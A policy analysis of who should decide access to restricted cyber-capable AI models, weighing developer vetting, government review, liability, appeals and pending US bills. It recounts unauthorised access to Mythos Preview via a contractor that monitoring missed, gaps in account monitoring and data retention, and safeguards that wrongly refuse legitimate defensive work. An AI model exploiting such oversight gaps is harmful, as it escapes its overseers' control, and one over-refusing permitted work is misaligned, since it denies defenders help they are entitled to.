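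Anthropic's programme already has delays. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. In a later version of its guidance, it sets a two-week target for Red Team Access and warns that high demand is slowing reviews. A testing firm must get that approval before it can apply to serve clients, and the second application takes about another week for each service. If the firm uses Claude through a cloud company, its access to Mythos starts about five business days after the first approval.

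Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Claims Journal reported. Adding those weeks to the process would have left many of them undiscovered for longer. The delay would have done less harm than the figure suggests, because repairs were already lagging behind discoveries.

A further institution can also hold up access after everyone else has agreed. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a US university research group that had won 25 seats on an AI service. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda, who led the group, asked whether the planned use was allowed, received an automated ticket, and eighteen days later still had no substantive answer. This is one case, told by the applicant, and the service was not a restricted model. But the provider could record the seats as awarded,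 and the university the request as received, while the group still had no permission for its planned work.

A deadline would help only if missing it had consequences. Automatic approval might be an acceptable consequence for Defense Access once an applicant has passed the identity check, but it would be reckless for a tier that covers interbank transfers. A body that missed a deadline for that tier should have to hand the case to another reviewer.

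### Who answers when an approved user does harm

Suppose a tester at a CREST-accredited firm with Red Team Access uses Mythos to break into a hospital. The tester has committed a crime, but it is harder to say who else is responsible, because everyone else involved might have done exactly what they promised. Persona correctly confirmed a name. CREST audited the firm but accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of what companies tell it. The firm attested to its background checks, its administrator gave the tester access, and Anthropic accepted the evidence and monitored the account.

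Contracts settle part of the question. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reads Anthropic's commercial terms as making the customer responsible for third-party claims connected to its use of the service, but cautions that this is not a legal ruling. An older version of Anthropic's terms also required customers to make reasonable efforts to keep their own users within Anthropic's rules. On ConductAtlas's reading, the testing firm would pay before Anthropic did. But the hospital never signed the contract and might still try to sue Anthropic, especially if the firm couldn't afford the damages.

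Lavinda also examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but many did not state who was liable for how people used the access. Two separate AI-assisted readings put that number at five and seven, differing over whether a duty to manage an account counts as liability.

As a remedy, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends identity checks, logging and a power of revocation for access to the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. In the hospital case, the logs would identify the tester and the firm, but would not show whether CREST had audited the firm carelessly or Anthropic had ignored a warning.

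*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but it would also weaken their financial incentive to vet users carefully, so the certifier would have to make good vetting a condition of the protection. Otherwise a victim of misuse, such as a hospital, would lose a possible source of compensation without becoming any safer.

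A better rule for a divided system would hold each body responsible for its own finding and the developer responsible for the decision to grant access. The record would then have to show which findings the developer relied on. *BioFirewall* does something similar for biological designs by attaching a digitally signed record that links each screening verdict to the material screened and the user's access tier. A record for users could link the identity check, the credential and the name of the final reviewer. If that record had a gap, the developer should be responsible by default, because only the developer could have withheld access until the record was complete.

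The same rule would require Anthropic and the US government to say who makes the final decision on Specialized Access. As things stand, if an approved tester damaged a power grid, each could blame the other's review. They could say who decides without disclosing intelligence about applicants or details of how the government measures models.

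## How accurately each decider can tell honest users from dangerous ones

Every decider will refuse some honest applicants and admit some dangerous ones. If it becomes stricter, it will admit fewer dangerous applicants but refuse more honest ones, and becoming more lenient does the opposite. It needs better information to reduce both errors.

### Why most refusals would be mistakes

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a restricted model and 10 of them are dangerous. A check that stops 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones would stop nine dangerous people and admit one, but it would also refuse about 2,000 honest people. Only about 1 in 223 refusals would be correct.

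The table shows what happens to the same 100,000 applicants when the check changes. All the rates are invented, and the fractions of a person are averages.

| Check | Dangerous people stopped | Dangerous people admitted | Honest people refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: stops 90%, wrongly refuses 2% | 9 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 in 223 |
| Better at spotting danger: 99% and 2% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1 in 203 |
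| Stricter with everyone: 99% and 10% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Better at recognising honesty: 90% and 0.2% | 9 | 1 | 200 | 1 in 23 |
| Search of criminal records only: 20% and 0.01% | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 in 6 |

Spotting more of the dangerous applicants makes the model safer but hardly changes the share of refusals that are correct, because there are so few dangerous applicants. Information that clears honest people raises that share much more. For example, a reviewer would have less reason to refuse Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, if they could confirm that software makers had credited her for reporting flaws. The records search wrongly refuses few honest people, but it lets in most of the dangerous ones.

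The results also depend heavily on how many applicants are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were dangerous, the original check would refuse 900 of them and 1,980 honest people, so nearly 1 in 3 refusals would be correct.

If only 10 applicants are dangerous, a refusal is weak evidence that the person refused is one of them. The original check is 45 times as likely to refuse a dangerous applicant as an honest one, but a refusal raises the chance that an applicant is dangerous only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 223. A second developer would therefore be unwise to reject Chebet just because the first one did.

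The original check turns away about 222 honest people for each dangerous person it stops, but it is still worthwhile if stopping that person prevents more harm than the 222 refusals cause. That is plausible for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, but less plausible for a tool that only confirms flaws somebody has already reported, because a refused defender may leave a flaw unfixed and a refused attacker can try an open-weight model.

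### What each decider knows about an applicant

| Decider | Before access | After access | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Identity documents, signals from the account and device, the applicant's own description | Requests to the model | A dishonest person with genuine documents |
| Government | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | New convictions or intelligence | A person with no record |
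| Employer or university | The person's work and conduct, often over years | Conduct at work, but not usually what the person asks the model | A trusted insider |
| Credentialing body | Exam results, or a firm's procedures | Complaints and periodic renewals | A skilled person with bad intentions |

Developers know little about a new user but learn more as the person uses the model. OpenAI, for instance, applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has widened the context its monitoring considers for these users. Wider context can help because a series of requests may look suspicious even when each one looks harmless.

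But a developer may see requests without knowing who made them. Companies that build services on OpenAI's models can attach a separate identifier to each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company doesn't do this and its traffic looks suspicious, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Honest users can then lose access because of one person's behaviour. If the company does attach identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

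Developers also can't always review what a user did. Anthropic normally requires participants in its Cyber Verification Program to allow data retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic's automated safeguards can still block requests as they arrive, but investigators would have less to examine if they became suspicious later.

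Governments can share some of what they know through published lists. Feldman and colleagues want hosts of biological AI tools to check users against lists that include the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations subject to special export restrictions. Such lists are easy to apply consistently, but they would miss a newly created front institute. Feldman and colleagues point out that financial regulators have found ways to detect people who hide behind complicated ownership. A government could use similar methods on a suspicious institute.

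Employers and universities have the best chance of judging intent, because they see how people behave when nobody is assessing an application. But a university can't normally see what its scientists do with a model on another organisation's servers. Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks miss gradual misuse unless someone also monitors use, and that monitoring can't establish who was responsible without verified identities. For the riskiest biological models, they suggest that a federal agency could also review individual researchers after their institutions have.

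That combination should be more accurate than any one decider because each would contribute information the others lack, but nobody has shown how much more accurate. Feldman and colleagues have not tested their scheme, and they acknowledge that hosts would have to adjust its thresholds with experience.

It would also do little to help Chebet, who has no employer and probably no government file. None of the deciders routinely checks with the companies that received her reports.

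### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI have published how many users they approved, but not how many applied or how many they refused. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) gives the total for Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not examine its individual choices. OpenAI gave no refusal figure when it expanded its cyber scheme in April, and the US government has not published a refusal rate for the customers it reviewed during the GPT-5.6 preview.

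A refusal rate wouldn't show how many refusals were mistakes. The FBI's low refusal rate for people seeking access to dangerous pathogens has the same limitation.

A decider could estimate its false refusals by investigating a random sample of rejected applicants more thoroughly. It could estimate false admissions by having testers submit dishonest applications and counting how many succeed. Neither developer has published results from such tests.

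Both companies admit that they make mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It also warned that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked, and its current guidance repeats that warning. An honest person can therefore be wrongly refused when applying and wrongly blocked when using the model.

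In February OpenAI warned that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them. In its documentation for GPT-6 Cyber, a much newer model, OpenAI still describes the safeguards as "being calibrated" and expects them to affect only "a small portion of traffic". Neither company gives figures for these terms. The 2% rate in the worked example could fairly count as "occasionally", but it would still mean refusing about 2,000 honest people.

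OpenAI has been more precise about how well its safeguards stop harmful requests. Before releasing its Astra model in September, it tested the model against attempts to get around its restrictions on cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI did not publish how often Astra refused legitimate requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended and said they might interrupt work not obviously related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

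Complaints on OpenAI's user forum describe what false refusals might look like, though they are only anecdotes. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reported being denied access after passing the identity check. The researcher said that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team, and that Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, several users said they lost access when their subscriptions lapsed and could not regain it after paying again. One person living in Estonia reported that the identity check repeatedly failed to read a residence permit.

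Nobody has independently checked these reports, and people who got in without trouble have little reason to post. The threads therefore can't show how often OpenAI refuses honest applicants. But if the reports are accurate, some refusals had more to do with software or subscriptions than with evidence of danger.

There is just as little evidence about false admissions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

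This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a count of all misuse. The result could reflect good vetting, or it could be that Mythos had far fewer users than Anthropic's other models or that Anthropic didn't detect some misuse.

### Mythos Preview reached people nobody had approved

In the best-documented failure to limit a restricted model to its approved users, a small online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it launched. Bloomberg first reported the incident on 21 April, and its source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

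Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence of access beyond those systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, later relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The company's response and the demonstration make it very likely that the access was real.

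The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, so the incident is not evidence that the model caused harm. But Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. Monitoring is supposed to be one of a developer's main advantages, but it apparently did not end the group's access before journalists reported it. Monitoring designed to detect attacks may miss unauthorized users who are doing harmless work.

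The incident doesn't fit neatly into the worked example, because these users bypassed vetting rather than being wrongly approved. It could have happened even if Anthropic had chosen every Glasswing partner perfectly. It could also have happened if a government had chosen the partners and the model had run on the same systems with the same contractors.

Other reported failures are harder to classify. American officials worried that some of Anthropic's approved partners had close links to China, but they published no evidence. OpenAI removed some individual users after finding a technical fault in its identity verification. The fault shows that OpenAI's checks can fail, but it doesn't show that any of those users were dangerous.

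### Approved organisations, dishonest employees and stolen accounts

The group that gained access to Mythos relied partly on an insider, a member who reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. A check on that company would not necessarily have revealed anything about the person.

The same weakness affects any programme that approves organisations. Suppose a developer approves 2,000 organisations and each gives access to 50 employees, so 100,000 people can use the model. If 1 in 10,000 of them is dangerous, as in the worked example, ten dangerous people have access even though every approved organisation is legitimate. Whether anyone stops those ten depends on their employers.

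Employers may be good at telling honest users from dangerous ones, especially if they know their staff, but staff change after the developer approves the organisation. Anthropic's approval of a whole Team plan, for example, would cover someone who joined the following month. The user caps in its higher tiers reduce the number of people who could abuse the model, but Anthropic still relies on the employer's word about most of them.

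OpenAI makes most organisations in its cyber programme cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone misuses their access, as it does in its biology programme, and the contract's usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A security firm might therefore lose far more from one dishonest employee than it paid for the model. This gives the firm a good financial reason to check its staff, but no new way to detect the dishonest ones. The employer of the American ransomware negotiator who helped extort his own clients already had good reason to avoid such a scandal.

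An accurate background check can also go out of date. An honest employee may later run into debt, come under pressure from a criminal gang or become angry with the company. Coworkers are more likely to notice such a change than a government that reviews the person every three years. But coworkers miss things too, and Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control system fully solves the problem of insiders.

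Stolen accounts are a danger even when every approved user is honest. The model responds to anyone logged in to an approved account, so a thief who takes one over gets the access the decider gave its owner, whether the owner had a security clearance, a university's endorsement or a perfect record with the developer.

The original check admitted about 98,000 people. If criminals take over 1 in 10,000 of their accounts in a year, there will be about ten intruders, as many as there were dangerous applicants. Even a perfect check on applicants would not stop these intruders. Once vetting is reasonably good, a developer may therefore gain more from protecting accounts than from asking applicants for more evidence.

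Physical security keys and short-lived credentials make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop an employee who willingly shares access. If these protections fail, the developer or the account's owner has to notice that somebody else is using the model. A developer may notice when a hospital's account is suddenly used to attack a bank. It is much less likely to notice a thief using a penetration-testing firm's account, because building exploits is part of the firm's normal work.

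## What gives anyone the authority to decide

A body can judge applicants accurately and still have no right to judge them. Supporters of the various deciders appeal to four grounds for such a right:

- Ownership: the firm that owns a model may choose its customers.
- Law: a legislature has given a body the power to decide and has set limits on it.
- Expertise: the body knows enough about the subject to decide well.
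- Consent: the people a decision affects have agreed to the arrangement, for instance by electing those who made the rules.

An organization needs more authority the further its decision reaches. If Anthropic turns away Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, it decides only for itself, and she can still apply to OpenAI. If a government forbids every developer to serve her, it also overrules companies that wanted her as a customer, so it needs a stronger justification.

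| Decider | Ownership | Law | Expertise | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong | No law appoints it, but it may generally refuse customers | Strong on the model, weak on strangers' intentions | Customers accept its terms, but the public has no say |
| US government | None | Strong under a statute, weak for the trusted-partner list | Strong on threats and known suspects | Americans can vote its leaders out, but foreign applicants cannot |
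| Professional body | None | Usually none, though the British state backs CHECK | Strong on skill | Members may have a vote, but other applicants don't |
| University or employer | None | Authority over its own staff only | Strong on its own staff | Staff accept its rules when they join |

Expertise is a poor reason to let a body make the decision, though it is a good reason to consult one. An experienced penetration tester can say whether Chebet's reports are sound. But testers have no special standing to decide how much danger the public should accept so that more defenders get a tool, because that is a question of values.

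No developer, government or credentialing body has the consent of everyone its decisions affect. Chebet can't vote in American elections and doesn't belong to CREST. Patients whose hospital runs vulnerable software have no contract with Anthropic. Executive Order 14409 did little for such people. It directed agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, mentioned no other group.

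### Ownership and its limits

Critics of private gatekeeping argue that companies now decide a public question. When Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, it chose whose software would get repaired first, and therefore which hospitals and banks would be safer for some months. Even a modest principle, such as serving credible defenders first, requires somebody to decide who is credible. An American company might name the firms whose software Americans use most, while a smaller country might name its own cybersecurity agency.

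OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, adding, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Just Security is suspicious of such offers, because a company working closely with government can benefit from the government's legitimacy while still shaping the rules.

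Developers can reply that declining to sell is an ordinary right. A locksmith doesn't need to hold public office to refuse to teach a stranger to pick locks, and nobody was entitled to Claude Mythos Preview. Somebody also had to decide in April, before any law covered the question. Releasing the model to everyone or withholding it from everyone would also have been a decision affecting the same hospitals.

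Glasswing had been running for more than three months when the main bill on advanced AI reached the House of Representatives on 23 July. The partners spent those months finding and fixing flaws, and waiting for a law would have delayed that work.

This reply is convincing for April, but it gets weaker with time. Urgency excuses a company for deciding alone when a new ability surprises it, but not for failing to consult anyone when it rewrites its criteria six months later, as Anthropic did in October.

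The right to refuse customers also has limits in other trades. A hotel may not turn guests away because of their race, and a water company usually can't cut off a household just because it dislikes the owner. The case for such limits is strongest when a refusal does serious harm and the customer has nowhere else to go. Chebet can more easily go elsewhere if several developers offer similar models. But if only one developer offers the capability she needs, its refusal works much more like a public ban, and ownership alone does little to justify it.

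### Government selection without a statute

A government can't claim authority from owning the models, so it depends heavily on law. The executive order cites no statute for its trusted-partner list, and the legal basis for the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June is also doubtful. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. The user has at most "potential access" to outputs that don't exist yet, and the department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

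If American courts treat a model or its outputs as protected speech, the Constitution would require a licensing law to set clear standards and provide for prompt decisions and court review. The government would also have to justify each refusal.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant writing in August 2026, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to how the American government does it. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for them, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

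| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the government had made public |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding | The order covers cyber capabilities and names the NSA's director as decider, but the threshold is classified |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days' access, with no clear start, grounds for extension or consequence when time runs out |
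| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published eligibility criteria | No criteria, although roughly 100 organisations had access |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | No published way to challenge a decision |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis | No duty to publish anything about the reviews |

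De Mooy calls the list of approved organisations "industrial policy without accountability" and considers it the least examined and potentially the most consequential part of the process. Large companies can negotiate their way onto such a list, but researchers, small firms and civil society groups have no standing to do so.

Developers do better than the government on eligibility under De Mooy's test, because applicants can read most of the developers' conditions, but they do no better on public reporting. The government still has the stronger claim to speak for the American public.

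### Moving the decision into national security

RUSI explains the government's secrecy as securitisation, the term in security studies for when officials or others present an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. A small circle then decides the issue without the usual debate, disclosure and oversight. RUSI finds signs of securitisation beyond the executive order. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States gave its own testing centre a new mandate focused on national security.

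RUSI argues that a narrow group is increasingly deciding who may use advanced models, when and on what terms, partly under rules that outsiders can't see. It doesn't deny that these models raise security concerns. It regards "trusted partner" as a political label used in place of a technical one, because it doesn't specify what a partner may do with a model or for how long. Thirty days of government access might be the minimum a cyber review needs, or only the period officials and companies could agree on.

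For contrast, RUSI points to the European Union, where the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. These powers concern the regulator's own access and don't settle which customers may use a model, but they show that a government can inspect advanced AI under a law that anyone can read.

The question of access was hardly part of open politics to begin with, although RUSI describes it as moving out. Legislators didn't debate the membership of Glasswing. The decision moved from companies to government, and the public had little part in it at either stage. The move still matters because secrecy is harder to challenge once officials classify the criteria. A company can reveal its criteria under pressure from customers or the press, but an official who reveals classified criteria may be committing a crime.

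Securitisation can also distort priorities. RUSI warns that focusing on the newest models may draw attention away from basic defences such as login security and protection against phishing. A hospital with weak passwords might gain more from fixing them than from a place on the trusted-partner list.

### Whether the thresholds have to be secret

The government's best reply is that published thresholds would help adversaries by revealing which attacks American agencies fear most. A foreign developer could also aim for a threshold, and a domestic one could train a model to score just below it and escape review.

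De Mooy answers that export control has dealt with this problem for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of cyber capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

The comparison is imperfect because measuring how well a model attacks software is harder than checking the length of an encryption key. It takes many tests, and the results depend partly on the tools testers give the model. A published description such as "can break into a defended network unaided" would leave developers unsure whether it covered borderline models.

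De Mooy proposes a simple public screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review, followed by a classified test that determines the result. The screen could be the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that computation is a poor measure of danger, because developers can stay just under the threshold, get more ability from the same computation, or add abilities with little computation after the main training. A computation threshold would need to be combined with tests of what the model can do. A screen would send some harmless models to review, but their developers would know in advance.

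Adversaries would also learn little from published broad categories that they don't already know. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have already published results showing what Mythos Preview could do. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the exact tests and pass marks than for the categories.

Experts with security clearances could check the secret parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides whether each model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper recommends giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

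This would make errors easier to catch, but the centres are more independent of the developers than of the government, because they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. That proposal would help applicants more directly.

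### Requests that are hard to refuse

A scheme can be formally voluntary and still leave companies little choice. Officials may persuade a company by showing it evidence it lacks. They can also offer contracts and status, or let the company worry about what will happen if it refuses. Two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI decided to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved, and all of these could have influenced that decision.

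RUSI points out that the rewards matter as well as the threats. A developer that gives the government early access may win more public contracts, so it might cooperate even if it dislikes the scheme. Each company also negotiates alone, so officials can press hardest on whichever is weakest at the time. RUSI thinks a shared, published standard would give companies firmer grounds for refusing an unusual demand.

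Informal requests are quick and can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee, but they are very hard to challenge. A court can examine a written order and the reasons for it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's call to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 gave a court no rule to strike down, and customers who had to wait had no official decision to contest.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why political use of these powers is a serious worry. According to RUSI, the dispute concerned the use of advanced models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. The Center for American Progress says the dispute began in February 2026. It says OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, and it believes OpenAI took note of that action.

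The administration said it issued the June export order because of national security and a method of getting around the models' safeguards, and those reasons may have been sincere. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The sequence of events therefore doesn't prove retaliation.

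Without published findings, outsiders couldn't tell whether a president issued an order to punish a company or out of fear of its model. After the G7 summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but RUSI wasn't reassured, because politics in Washington can change quickly. If a company's standing depends on its relationship with the president, its approved users may lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

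The Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. There is no public evidence that they have done this with a restricted model, but a scheme that keeps its conditions secret would make such a demand hard to detect.

The James Madison Institute, which favors free markets, concludes that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with government testers, without new legal powers for the government. The events of June count against that preference, because officials pressured companies without any new statute. But the institute's warning also applies to critics who want Congress to act, since a law can make a choke point permanent. The danger depends a good deal on whether the law requires officials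 to give reasons, sets time limits and lets a court intervene.

### What the pending bills say about access

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), contains one rule on who must get access. Large developers would have to give eligible maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models for cybersecurity, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Chebet would benefit only if she maintained such software, since finding flaws in other people's code wouldn't be enough. The draft also orders a study of government pressure on AI companies over content, but not over which customers they serve.

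Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of the draft into a separate bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not include the rule for open-source maintainers or set eligibility criteria for users, but three of its provisions would affect access.

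Developers would have to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on a new model when they release it, which would probably cover the rules of an access tier. They could delay publication if they supplied the model under confidentiality for security reasons and sent the report to the Commerce Department. The terms of a private preview like Glasswing might therefore stay secret until a wider release.

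The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could, for example, shut out all foreign nationals or all individuals without an employer. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it by making new findings.

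These limits are much stricter than anything in the executive order, but courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had made it final. The shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so under the bill a similar shutdown could begin and end before a judge ruled on it. The Secretary would have to give the company a preliminary basis for the order and send it to Congress within three days, but wouldn't have to publish the order while it was provisional.

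Finally, the bill would make these emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would close off some uses of export controls. But an official who cited a lesser danger could argue that the clause didn't apply. The clause would also do little about informal pressure. It would make unauthorised actions unenforceable and let developers sue, but requests aren't enforceable anyway, and a company that fears the government is unlikely to sue it.

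Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above similar thresholds. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The reported provisions don't cover who may use a restricted model, so the developer would presumably still decide.

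Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would require the government to prove the risk to a court before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

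Companies have an interest in limiting the government's power over their products. But the high bar for using that power, which alarms safety advocates, would also protect a developer and its users from an administration that wants to punish the developer. Requiring court approval first makes political misuse harder but slows the response to an emergency. The FRONTIER Act allows a faster response at a greater risk of misuse, which its 45-day limit is meant to contain.

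## What a refused applicant can do

A wrongful refusal does less harm if the applicant can get it corrected quickly. A fair appeal has five elements:

- Notice: the decider tells applicants that it has refused them or withdrawn their access.
- Reasons: the decider explains the refusal in enough detail for the applicant to answer it.
- A new reviewer: someone who did not make the first decision examines the case.
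- A deadline: the reviewer has to decide by a certain date.
- A remedy: the reviewer can reverse the decision, and anyone who relied on it has to accept the correction.

The US Constitution requires something similar when the government takes away a person's liberty or property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016), officials must normally give the person notice and a chance to be heard by a neutral party. Courts decide what else the government must do by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interests.

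This rule doesn't bind private companies, but they could sensibly weigh the same factors. A researcher who wants help confirming a reported flaw may need only a quick review of the refusal. A testing firm that loses Red Team Access halfway through a contract has more at stake and deserves a fuller hearing.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government offer

As of December 2026, the published procedures for restricted cyber models fall well short of these five elements.

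| Element | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak, for individuals | US trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email | A message during verification, or a notice when access ends | No published procedure |
| Reasons | None promised | Some when access ends, but no details of the checks behind a refusal | No published procedure |
| New reviewer | None named | None named | No published procedure |
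| Deadline | A new application has the usual targets | None | No published procedure |
| Remedy | A new application after seven days | Another attempt, if the verification process offers one | No published procedure |

Reapplying can fix simple mistakes. Anthropic advises refused applicants to check that they used the right account and applied correctly as a business or an individual. But an applicant who doesn't know why they were refused may correct the wrong thing, and the same reviewer may repeat a mistake.

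Repeated applications also give dangerous people more chances. If each of a criminal's applications had an independent 10% chance of success, ten applications would give a 65% chance of at least one approval. With a seven-day wait and a two-day review, ten applications would take about three months. Anthropic may compare new applications with old ones, which would make this harder.

Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it wrongly banned their accounts, and its Safeguards team investigates those cases. The company could let refused applicants appeal in a similar way.

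OpenAI is stricter about second attempts. Its support staff cannot reverse a decision, and in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, they told a refused researcher that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The company explains more when it withdraws access because of a user's subscription or security settings. Its notice identifies the requirement the user no longer meets, and the user can fix the problem and reapply.

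Users have less recourse when OpenAI itself makes the mistake. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another forum thread, a user reported losing access in August after more than a month without trouble. Support reportedly blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply, but the user failed the new eligibility check. Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. The new result may have been correct, since the fault could have let ineligible people through the first time, but the user had no way to find out.

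Organisations left off the trusted-partner list have no published way to contest their exclusion, and Executive Order 14409 gives them no right they could enforce in court. De Mooy proposes giving developers written reasons and an appeal. Excluded organisations would need the same rights, because a developer may have little reason to use its influence to help a small customer.

Appeals need not take much staff time. In the earlier worked example, the check refused about 2,000 honest applicants and nine dangerous ones out of 100,000. If all of them appealed and each case took an hour, one full-time reviewer could handle them in about a year.

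The larger problem would be approving some dangerous applicants. Suppose the reviewer cleared 80% of the honest people and 10% of the dangerous ones. About 1,600 honest people would get access, but the expected number of dangerous users would rise from 1 to 1.9. Appeals for the most dangerous capabilities therefore need better evidence, such as an interview or a call to the companies that received the applicant's reports, and more time to gather it.

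### What the no-fly list shows about secret evidence

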